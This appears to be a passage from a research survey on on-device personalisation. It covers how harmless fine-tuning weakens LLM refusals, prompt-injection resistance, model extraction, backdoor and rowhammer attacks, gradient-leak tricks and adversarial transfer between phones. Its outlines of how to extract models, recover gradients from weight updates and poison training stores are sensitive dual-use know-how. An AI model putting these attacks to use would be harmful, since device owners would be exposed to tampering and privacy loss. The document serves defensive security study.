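Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about pictures. Training made one pass through the data. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

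| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation.

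Training Llama-2 on Alpaca generally made it more harmful when the learning rate was higher or the batches were smaller. A phone with little memory has to use small batches, so a developer can't assume that fine-tuning will be as safe on the phone as it was in datacentre tests. More passes over the data didn't necessarily make the model more harmful, possibly because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

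### Newer and smaller models

The effect persists in newer models, but it depends heavily on the data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, most by training LoRA adapters on 1,600 examples. They counted refusal as weakened if the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points after fine-tuning.

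Across three LoRA runs per dataset on seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training and 34% to 59% after LoRA training on these three datasets. After full fine-tuning on the same data, it complied with 53.5% to 84.4%. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although the maths problems weakened refusal in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

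Fine-tuning on a few hundred ordinary examples can be enough to weaken a model's safety training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points, and 9 of those points came within the first 25 training steps, or 200 examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report even faster damage in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, with harmful answers to up to 85.7% of test requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. They found that LoRA reduced this early damage but protected less as the dataset grew.

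Results for models small enough for a phone are more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on four tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and reading comprehension. The share of harmful answers from Llama-3.2-1B rose from 9.39% to between 10.65% and 17.14%, depending on the task. For Qwen-3-4B, the share fell from 27.01% to between 5.18% and 14.15% after training on three of the tasks, but rose to 48.74% after training on multiple-choice science questions.

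That last figure is misleading. The multiple-choice training had taught Qwen to reply with a single letter, which it often did even for harmful requests. Llama Guard, the model that judged the answers, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

Fine-tuning made another small model more cautious. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters refused 82% of harmful requests before ordinary LoRA training on harmless data and 95% afterwards. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a personal model will refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning.

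Sent messages probably resemble Alpaca more than maths problems, because they contain free-form replies to many kinds of requests. That would put a reply-drafting assistant in the riskier group, but this is a guess, because Cao and colleagues used public datasets rather than anyone's messages.

Personal data can also weaken behaviour that refusal tests don't cover. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning can make a model share information from its context or memory inappropriately while still doing well on standard safety tests. Data that contributed to this included personal user data, emotional conversations and examples of proactive help, all of which an assistant might learn from.

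Reward models score answers and can guide a language model's training. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) found that fitting them to individual users' preferences made them worse at judging safety and reasoning on two of three datasets.

Resistance to deliberately crafted prompts may change less. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless data raised the average attack success rate by only 1.6 percentage points, to 20.4%. Fine-tuning on legal or cybersecurity texts raised the rate more.

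### Refusals depend on the first few words

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each token depends on those before it. For a request $x$ and a harmful answer $h$ whose first token is $h_1$,

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_{>1}$ is the rest of the answer. Safety training can make the whole product small by reducing only the first factor. Suppose that factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.0009. If later training happens to raise the first factor to 0.5, the probability jumps to 0.45, even though nothing has changed in how the model continues.

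In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe safety alignment as shallow when it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot", so it could already continue a refusal that had been started for it. When they compared the two versions token by token on harmful answers, the predicted probabilities differed most for the first few tokens.

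Ordinary instruction data could disturb the way a model begins its refusals, because it contains many answers that start helping immediately. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2 on conversation summaries. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4% with ordinary training, but only to 3.2% when they limited how far training could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens.

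This is strong evidence that the opening matters, but the opening can't explain all of the damage. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also found that leaving the first five tokens out of training improved safety. However, it traced some of the damage to later tokens, including apparently harmless ones.

### Models still recognise harmful requests

Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning might make a model forget its safety training. The model might then no longer distinguish a request for bomb-making instructions from one for a cake recipe. Cao and colleagues tested this by looking at the model's internal activity.

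Researchers trained a probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to each fine-tuned version. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a request is harmful. If fine-tuning had erased the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the probe would have stopped working.

At the last token of the request, it separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. The gap between its scores for the two groups, relative to their spread, was 0.97 to 1.13 times its original size. Even a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests distinguished them internally from harmless ones.

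The change appeared slightly later, at the last token before the answer. Versions with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation there, compared with 87% in the others. The more separation a version had lost, the more its compliance with harmful requests had risen (rank correlation −0.87 between compliance and remaining separation). So the model still detects the harmful request, but this detection is less likely to lead to a refusal.

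These results rule out only the kind of forgetting in which a model no longer recognises harm. A model can still lose its tendency to refuse. The probe was also less reliable on requests from new sources, where versions with weakened refusal kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request. Nor can a probe show whether the model uses the information it detects.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by translating the activity in each layer into word predictions. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the layers, but the signal for compliance rose in earlier layers and reached a higher level. A few safety examples could restore refusal, which also suggests that much of the model's safety training remained.

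### Do safety and new tasks compete for the same weights?

Another explanation is that the weight changes useful for the new task point in the opposite direction from those made during safety training. Gradient updates on some harmless examples would then make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If such examples were the main cause, removing them from the fine-tuning data should prevent most of the damage.

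Guo and colleagues compared fine-tuning on examples whose gradients conflicted strongly with safety, examples with little conflict, and a random selection. All three weakened refusal to a similar degree, so fine-tuning can weaken refusal even without strongly conflicting examples.

Guo and colleagues propose instead that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights near the model's output. To find them, they use the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of the correct refusal to request $i$, averaged over $N$ requests in a matrix:

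$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The largest eigenvalue of $\hat F$ measures sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this eigenvalue increased 11.2-fold in part of the last layer for refusals, but only about 1.2-fold for science questions.

That increase may be a result of weaker refusal rather than its cause. The gradient of a log-probability tends to grow when the model assigns the target answer a lower probability, so the measure should rise whenever refusals become rarer, whatever the reason. Guo and colleagues also swapped internal activity between the original and fine-tuned models and found the largest effect on refusal in the final layer. But that layer's activity directly determines the next word, so copying it necessarily copies the choice between refusing and complying. Cao and colleagues saw the change begin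 earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

The best-supported account is that fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the step between recognising a harmful request and starting to refuse it. It's still unclear why some datasets disrupt this step much more than others.

### Resistance to prompt injection

*CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) reports the closest measurements for prompt injection, from seven models fine-tuned on 54,928 cybersecurity examples. Llama 3.1 8B's security score against prompt injection fell from 0.95 to 0.15, and all seven models became less resistant to every type of attack tested. But the examples deliberately included malware and phishing material, so the results don't show what fine-tuning on ordinary messages would do. There appears to be no published measurement for purely harmless personal data.

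Many small models have little resistance to prompt injection for fine-tuning to weaken. In *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), an undefended Qwen3-4B followed the injected instruction in every AlpacaFarm test and in 97.3% of SEP tests, two sets of simple injection attacks. Defensive fine-tuning reduced these rates to 1.0% and 5.8%, and lowered the model's usefulness on SEP only from 75.4% to 73.0%. A phone that started with such a defended model could lose much more resistance, so someone should test whether the defence still works after overnight training on the owner's messages.

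Some fine-tuning may even help a model resist prompt injection. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tests a defence called JATMO, which trains a model for one narrow task, such as summarising. JATMO starts from a base model that hasn't learned to follow general instructions, so an injected command has less to exploit. The tests showed a trade-off between security and summary quality. A phone assistant has to follow many kinds of instructions, so it can't easily use this defence.

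### Adding safety examples

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues added 250 such examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still far above the original model's 5.5%.

Adding safety examples to the training data would work on a phone, since the app could include them in a small file. If the owner had 500 messages, adding 250 examples of similar length would make training take about 50% longer.

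Developers can also strengthen refusals before they ship the shared model. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. The model lost less of its safety when it was later fine-tuned on harmless data. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed harmful answers about three times as strongly in total as a standard method, and that the effect extended well beyond the first words of an answer.

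Another option is to delete selected weights before the model reaches the phone, as in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). Measured after LoRA training on Dolly, the deletion lowered the harmfulness score of Llama-3.1-8B by 88%, from 0.300 to 0.036, but that of Qwen2.5-32B by only 31.8%.

### Protecting the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues limited changes to the opening by reducing the training signal for a token once the model had moved too far. For the token at position $t$, they multiply the usual gradient by

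$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (p_t/q_t)^{\beta_t}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model being trained gives the token, $q_t$ is the probability from the original model, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the limit is. The weight starts at 1 because the two models are identical at first. $\beta_t$ was set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If training doubles a token's probability, its weight drops to 0.4 when $\beta_t$ is 2, but only to about 0.97 when $\beta_t$ is 0.1.

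The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time before training, were:

| Training data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, limited | Task score, ordinary | Task score, limited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

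This remedy suits a phone that trains an adapter, because the phone can switch the adapter off and use the original model to compute $q_t$ once for each example. The main drawback may be weaker personalisation. Someone who starts every message with "Hiya" wants the assistant to learn the tokens that this method protects from change.

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a related method that leaves training unchanged and adds a safe opening to the model's responses at run time. Guo and colleagues found that a fixed refusal-style opening could halve harmful answers. A phone could do this with little extra computation, but it would need to avoid refusing harmless requests.

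### Restricting the adapter

SafeLoRA limits the direction in which an adapter can change the model. It subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of the safety-trained version and treats the difference as the safety direction. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects the adapter's changes onto that direction if they differ too much from it.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and safety on small models. The LoRA columns in this table show the most accurate LoRA version, while the SafeLoRA columns show the least harmful SafeLoRA version, so the comparison somewhat favours SafeLoRA on safety.

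| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful answers | SafeLoRA: accuracy | SafeLoRA: harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B, maths | 35.78% | 11.23% | 31.08% | 5.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.40% | 10.76% | 46.33% | 5.98% |
| Qwen-3-4B, maths | 72.78% | 8.46% | 78.09% | 6.59% |
| Qwen-3-4B, science | 75.27% | 14.15% | 76.80% | 8.31% |

Llama became safer but lost up to nine points of accuracy, while Qwen improved on both measures. For the larger Qwen-3-8B on science questions, however, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy from 77.73% to 67.80% and raised the rate of harmful answers from 5.71% to 6.57%.

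The projection needs no extra training or data, which is convenient on a phone, but it needs the weights of the model without safety training, or matrices the developer has computed from them. These could take up a lot of storage. SaLoRA, a related method designed to preserve the model's internal response to safety prompts, raised the refusal rate of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 99%, compared with 95% for ordinary LoRA.

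### Testing the model again after training

Because these remedies work unevenly, the phone should test each new personal model before using it. The developer can't do this centrally if the model never leaves the device. The usual method is to have the model answer harmful requests and another language model judge the answers, but the judges Cao and colleagues used have 27 and 31 billion parameters, far too large for most phones.

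A test using their probe would take less computation. The developer could train the probe on the shared model and ship it with a fixed set of requests. The phone would run each request through the personal model once, without generating an answer, and check how well the probe still separates harmful from harmless requests just before the answer would begin. Within each of the eight models, fine-tuned versions with poorer separation tended to show larger rises in harmful compliance (correlations from −0.69 to −0.93). The measure doesn't give a compliance rate, and the same value can mean different things for different models, so the developer would have to set a pass mark for each shared model.

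A single safety test can also mislead. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Llama-8B became safer after maths training according to one set of harmful requests and less safe according to another. They also recommend checking that the answers are coherent, to avoid mistakes like the one with single-letter replies. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found that harmless training in several languages affects safety unevenly, so testing only in English isn't enough for an owner who writes in Spanish and Tagalog.

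If the personal model fails, the phone can delete the new adapter and return to the shared model, whose weights LoRA never changed. With full fine-tuning, the phone would need to keep a second copy of the whole model to be able to go back.

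## What an attacker gains when the device can train the model

Attacks on models that never change after installation show what an attacker can do without on-device training, which gives a baseline for judging how much risk the training adds.

### Attacks on models that only run

Anyone can download and unpack an Android app, and the model inside often has a recognisable file ending such as .tflite. The systematic review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Encryption only partly helps, because the app has to decrypt the model before running it, and an attacker can then copy it from the memory of their own phone. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that 41% of machine-learning apps didn't protect their models, and that 66% of the protected ones were still open to extraction.

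An extracted model usually can't compute the gradients that PGD needs, because phone formats omit support for them. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents REOM, a tool that restores this support by converting the model to ONNX, an exchange format, and then to PyTorch, a framework that can compute gradients. Existing converters worked on only 16 of 244 models from real apps. REOM converted 92.6% of the 244 models by removing or replacing, before conversion, the parts that phone formats add for speed, such as 8-bit arithmetic.

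Zhou and colleagues then attacked nine image classifiers, using either the converted model or a similar public model as a stand-in. The abstract reports that attack success rose from 10.23% to 89.03% with perturbations a hundred times smaller, but both figures come from one classifier. At the largest perturbation size, PGD on the converted models made the classifiers mislabel 96% to 100% of the pictures they had classified correctly, compared with 2% to 41% for PGD on the public models. At the smallest size, success with the converted models ranged from 0.6% for a sign-language classifier to 89% for the classifier in the abstract.

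Attackers can also exploit the public model that an app's developer started from. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) collected 63,112 Android apps and found TFLite models in 394. Of these, 280 used only an unmodified Google framework, and 53 of the remaining 114 contained fine-tuned versions of public models. Huang and Chen identified the public model by comparing layers, and worked out which layers the developer had frozen by checking which weights were still identical to the public model's. They then fine-tuned the public model in the same way to recognise two classes, and used this copy to craft adversarial images.

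The attack worked on 38 of the 53 apps. It fooled a skin-cancer app with 47 of 50 pictures, a traffic-sign app with 38 of 50 and an app that recognises banknotes with 28 of 50. Huang and Chen could inspect the whole fine-tuned model, but someone attacking a stranger's personal model would normally have only the shared one.

TYPHON, one of the newest attacks in Huang and colleagues' 2026 review, changes the model itself. It builds a writable copy of an extracted model, calculates new values for selected weights without any training, and writes them in. The altered model can carry a backdoor and still work normally on ordinary inputs. The difficult part is finding the right weights among millions. THEMIS, a tool with the same lead author, also makes extracted models writable, but to add ownership marks. Huang and colleagues report that it worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play. A read-only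 format therefore does little to stop an attacker from altering an extracted copy.

### Getting the attack onto someone else's phone

In all of these attacks, the attacker works on a phone they control. To use TYPHON against someone else, they'd have to persuade that person to install a repackaged app, or break into their phone. To fool the skin-cancer app, they'd have to alter the victim's photo of their skin before it reaches the model.

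Access to a model doesn't give an attacker control over what the victim feeds it. Huang and colleagues consider the tampering needed to gain that control impractical and easy to detect once an app is on a user's phone. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) argues that a picture crafted on one phone can fool the model on another.

### What training adds

Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT* explains how to build a trainable model for an Android app. An ordinary model file has only a function for making predictions, but a trainable one also has functions for training, saving and restoring the model. Huang and colleagues expect training to expose gradients, weight updates and user data while it runs. Most of what follows is reasoned from how the software works, but one attack has been demonstrated.

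The clearest change is that the weights become writable. In Google's sample code, the app saves its trained weights to a file in its private storage and later loads them without checking who wrote the file. Anyone who could replace that file would control the personal model without repackaging the app. Android normally keeps other apps out of this storage, so the attacker would first need a flaw in the app or in the phone's isolation.

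An attacker could also benefit from reading the adapter file. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that adapters concentrate private knowledge in a small file that is easier to steal or probe than a whole model. An attacker who steals the adapter and already has the shared model can mount a white-box attack.

Training also brings gradients onto the phone. Google's sample network starts with a fully connected layer, $h = Wx + b$, where $x$ is the picture. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to $h$, then

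$$\nabla_b \ell = g, \qquad \nabla_W \ell = g x^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_x \ell = W^{\top} g$$

An attacker could run the train function on a single picture on their own phone and compare the biases $b$ before and after. The change is $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Reversing its sign and multiplying by $W^{\top}$ gives the pixel gradient, up to a positive factor. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the attacker wouldn't need to know $\eta$. They could reload the old weights and repeat this for every PGD step, without using REOM.

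The gain is modest because REOM already works on most models. The trick also requires a trainable, fully connected first layer. If the app trains only the last layer, the trick gives the gradient with respect to that layer's inputs, and the attacker still needs a way to carry that gradient back to the pixels.

An attacker who can read the weight and bias changes from a training step on a single photo can recover that photo. In the middle equation, dividing a row of the weight change by the matching bias change gives $x$, the photo. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers training examples from LoRA gradients in federated learning when a malicious server designs the model to make this easy. Malware that could read a photo app's memory would probably copy the photos directly instead of reconstructing them from weight changes.

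A third addition is the store of training examples. An app that only classifies photos doesn't need to keep the owner's corrections as training data, but one that trains overnight has to keep photos and labels until the run. An attacker who can edit the store can influence the model without touching its weights, and can do so again at every later run if nobody cleans the store. The operating system may not help if the training app itself is malicious, because access controls stop protecting data once the user has granted an app access to it (*DataGuard*, 2026).

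The update process is also a target. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) run training as a background job that can pause and resume, for uses such as nightly personalisation. A job like this has to store its unfinished state, which an attacker could also alter. An attacker who could trigger training repeatedly might also drain the battery.

*DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues) demonstrated an attack on the update process, though on computers with DDR3 and DDR4 memory, not phones. It used rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The attack flipped bits while the victim was fine-tuning the model, so the training process built on the altered weights and saved the result. If the model were only running, the damage would disappear when the computer reloaded the weights from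 storage.

The backdoors worked on an average of 97.8% of inputs with the trigger, after 11 to 49 flipped bits in total, and ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.1% on average. Further training can make a model forget a backdoor, so the attack flipped bits at several points during the training run to stabilise it.

Some of the attack's assumptions fit a phone. The attacker is assumed to know the original model, which is realistic when the same model ships to everyone, and to run an ordinary program without special privileges. But the attack also assumes that the victim trains every layer. If a phone trains only an adapter, bit flips in the frozen weights would disappear the next time those weights are reloaded. The attacker would then have to flip bits in the much smaller adapter or influence its training indirectly.

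### Why the developer can no longer check the model

A developer can protect a fixed model with a cryptographic hash $H$, a function that turns a file into a short digest. Changing even one bit of the file changes the digest. The developer publishes $H(w_0)$ for the shared weights $w_0$, and the phone loads only a copy whose digest matches. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a version in which the developer signs a list of digests, one for each model file. In a test, this check accepted the original model and rejected one with a backdoor added after signing. It can't detect a model that was already malicious when the developer signed it, or changes made in memory after the check.

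After one night of training, the phone has the weights

$$w_1 = w_0 + \Delta_1$$

and $H(w_1)$ no longer matches $H(w_0)$, even if nothing went wrong. The developer can't publish the right digest in advance, because $\Delta_1$ depends on the owner's photos, the order in which the phone used them and even how its chip rounds numbers. If a million phones train every night, they produce a million new models by morning. The developer tested the shared model before release, but has never seen any of these.

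The phone could compute $H(w_1)$ itself when training ends, sign it and check it before each use. This would catch malware that swaps the file during the day, but not poisoned examples or bits flipped during training, because the phone would sign the corrupted result. Malware that controlled the training app could also have the phone sign any weights.

Another possibility is to audit the training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that records hashes during fine-tuning so that an auditor can check the computation later. With LoRA, it saves only the small adapter at each checkpoint, but it still stores as many activations and gradients as it would for full fine-tuning. That is a lot of data for a phone to store, and the auditor would need the owner's photos to recompute the training steps, even though the photos were supposed to stay on the device.

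### Checks that still work in part

Keeping the adapter separate from the shared model lets the phone continue to check the hash of the shared weights, $H(w_0)$, at every start. An attacker then has to put any lasting change into the adapter, which is easier to inspect and delete. But the hash does not cover the adapter, and a backdoor can fit entirely inside one.

The phone should also record which version of the shared model the adapter belongs to. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) found a public adapter that was listed for Llama 3.1 but whose settings file named Llama 3 as its base. On the wrong model, the adapter caused large, erratic changes in behaviour, although its overall size looked normal. The same mismatch could occur on a phone if an app update replaces the shared model but keeps the old adapter.

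A developer might want proof, without seeing a personal model's weights, that the model has stayed close to the shared one. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, designed cryptographic proofs that the difference between two models is limited in overall size, has low rank or affects few weights. They note that a model within these limits may still behave harmfully.

The paper's size check also looks weaker than claimed. It multiplies the changes by random signs, adds them up and tests whether the total stays below a threshold $\tau$. If the permitted size is $\varepsilon = 1$ and the permitted error rate is 1%, the paper's formulas give 19 tests with $\tau = 4.06$, and its theorem implies that any change larger than 1.34 should fail with 99% probability. But if an attacker changes only one weight, by 4, every total is exactly 4 or −4, so the change always passes. The rank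 check doesn't have this flaw, but if a phone stores its adapter as two thin matrices, their dimensions already give the maximum rank.

The phone can test a new personal model's behaviour directly. The developer could ship 200 labelled pictures, and the phone could reject the model if it gets too many wrong. The phone could also measure robust accuracy overnight, since ten-step PGD on 200 pictures takes 2,000 forward and backward passes, about as many as training the whole network for 40 epochs on 48 photos.

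Neither test would find a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear in the test pictures. The developer's pictures also can't cover albums the owner invented. The phone could set aside some of the owner's corrections for testing, but an attacker who poisoned the collection may have poisoned those too.

If a test fails, the phone can return to the shared model, which in LiteRT means deleting the file of trained weights and restarting. The phone should also delete any half-finished training run and check the stored examples, or the next night's training could bring the problem back. Keeping several dated adapters would preserve more of the personalisation, if someone can tell when the attack began.

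### Obfuscation and secure hardware

Developers can make a model harder to steal or alter by obfuscating it, or scrambling its structure or weights so that only the app can run it properly. They can also use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor with protected memory that even the phone's operating system can't read. Arm's TrustZone is the most common TEE on phones and similar devices.

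Huang and colleagues compiled the overheads of several defences for models used only for inference. ModelObfuscator and DynaMO scramble the model, while MMGuard ties it to one app and checks its hash. *TZ-LLM* (2025) runs a whole language model under TrustZone. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) and GradSec protect selected layers during training as well as inference. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud and Nitu, 2022) presents GradSec, which is designed for federated learning.

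| Defence | Protection | Reported cost | Supports training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelObfuscator | Structural similarity to the original falls to 0.67 | About 1% more delay, 20% more memory, 3.2 to 59.8 MB larger app | No |
| DynaMO | Weight extraction falls from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory | No |
| MMGuard | Stolen or altered models stop working | 449 ms longer start-up on average | No |
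| TZ-LLM | Weights and intermediate data stay in the TEE | First token 5.2% to 28.3% later, later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% slower | No |
| DarkneTZ | Chosen last layers stay in the TEE | 3% for the output layer, up to 10% with all secure memory in use | Yes |
| GradSec | Sensitive layers stay in the TEE | Up to 56% less training time than earlier TEE systems | Yes |

MMGuard's hash check would reject a model as soon as training changed any weights the hash covers. TZ-LLM would need more than a larger memory budget to support training. The standard interface to a phone's neural processor only runs models, so Zheng and colleagues had to build their own way of computing gradients with the processor. A secure version would have to do this under TrustZone's restrictions.

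DarkneTZ fits last-layer personalisation well. Edge devices typically give a TEE only about 16 MiB of memory, but a last layer that maps 1,000 features to 20 albums has 20,000 weights, or about 80 kB. LoRA is a worse fit because it usually adds weights to many layers, so the TEE would have to run computations throughout the network.

Mo and colleagues tested DarkneTZ on a development board similar to a phone, against attackers trying to find out whether a particular example was in the training data. Hiding just the output layer in a trusted execution environment (TEE) left the attackers doing no better than guessing. GradSec also targets privacy attacks. Neither evaluation measures how well a TEE prevents tampering with training.

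Obfuscation is weaker when a private model closely resembles a public one. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues recovered scrambled language-model weights by comparing their directions with those of public pre-trained weights. A personal model could be open to the same attack, since an attacker can get the shared model and fine-tuning may have changed it only slightly. The researchers' improved scrambling method, ArrowCloak, cuts the overhead by a factor of 2.83 compared with putting the whole model in a TEE, but they measured this on Intel SGX, a TEE for PC and server processors.

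*LoREnc* (2026) encrypts the shared weights and the adapters, and keeps the keys in a TEE. It is designed to stop unauthorised copying of adapters that a developer distributes. Adoption is another obstacle, because few current mobile products use TEEs to protect their models, according to *THEMIS*.

Even a trusted execution environment (TEE) that ran the whole training process would still get its photos and labels from the ordinary part of the phone. If someone had put thirty stickered pictures in the "receipts" album, the TEE would train on them correctly and protect the resulting backdoored model from tampering.

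## Whether an attack built on one device works on another

An attacker can craft a picture to attack a phone they have never touched. They extract the shared model from their own copy of the app, use PGD to alter a photo of a receipt until the model classifies it as a cat, and post the altered photo in a group chat. If the model on someone else's phone also misclassifies the photo, the attack has transferred. Huang and Chen's attacks on Android apps relied on the same effect, starting from a public model.

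Transfer is guaranteed while both phones run the unchanged shared model, but some attacks stop working once the victim's phone has trained its copy.

### Why attacks transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer through gradients. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the pixels, and $g_V$ the same gradient for the victim's model. Suppose the attacker may move the picture by a total distance $\varepsilon$, meaning the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The best small change follows $g_A$, and it raises the victim's loss by about

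$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, \frac{g_A \cdot g_V}{\|g_A\|} = \varepsilon \, \|g_V\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Someone who had the victim's own model would get the full $\varepsilon \|g_V\|$, so a transferred attack has $\cos\theta$ times the effect of a direct one. At 60 degrees it has half the effect, and at 90 degrees it has none. The approximation works best for small changes and for models whose loss doesn't curve much.

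Researchers call this cosine gradient alignment. The formula also contains $\|g_V\|$, the size of the victim's gradient, which measures how strongly the model reacts to small pixel changes in general. A defence can therefore make the victim's gradient smaller, which helps against all attackers, or turn it away from the attacker's, which helps only against attackers who don't have the personal model.

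A second measure, inter-boundary distance, compares where two models change their answers. Starting from a picture $x$, move in a fixed direction $d$ and record the distance $N_d$ at which each model's answer changes. The measure is the difference:

$$I_d = \left| N_d(h_A, x) - N_d(h_V, x) \right|$$

If the attacker's model $h_A$ changes its answer after the input moves a distance of 3, and the victim's model $h_V$ after 5, a perturbation just large enough to fool $h_A$ won't fool $h_V$.

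### Forty devices attacking each other

In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of attacks between devices. They simulated 40 devices with uneven shares of the data and had every device attack every other one. The attacks used ten steps of PGD and could change a picture by a Euclidean (L2) distance of at most 4.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, that is about 0.08 per number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is roughly 21/255, a much looser limit than the usual 8/255.

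An insider in these tests is a device that took part in the training and attacks with its own model. An outsider trains a separate model with a different random seed. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, insider attack | Robust accuracy, outsider attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One shared model | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Separate local models | 38% | 33% | 38% |
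| Personalised models (FedEM) | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| One shared model, adversarial training | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Separate local models, adversarial training | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Personalised models, adversarial training (pFedDef) | 66% | 48% | 62% |

For an app that anyone can install, the insider column matters more, since anyone can get the shared model.

Without adversarial training, the separate local models resisted insiders best, but they misclassified 62% of ordinary pictures, so few owners would want one. The personalised models resisted insiders less well than the local models but better than the shared model. Their accuracy under attack was 13%, compared with zero for the shared model, so most attacks still succeeded.

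The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on the victim's own pictures but robust accuracy on perturbed pictures from the attacker's data. A local model that had seen few trucks would misclassify many of another device's trucks even without an attack, so the table may overstate the damage to the local and personalised models.

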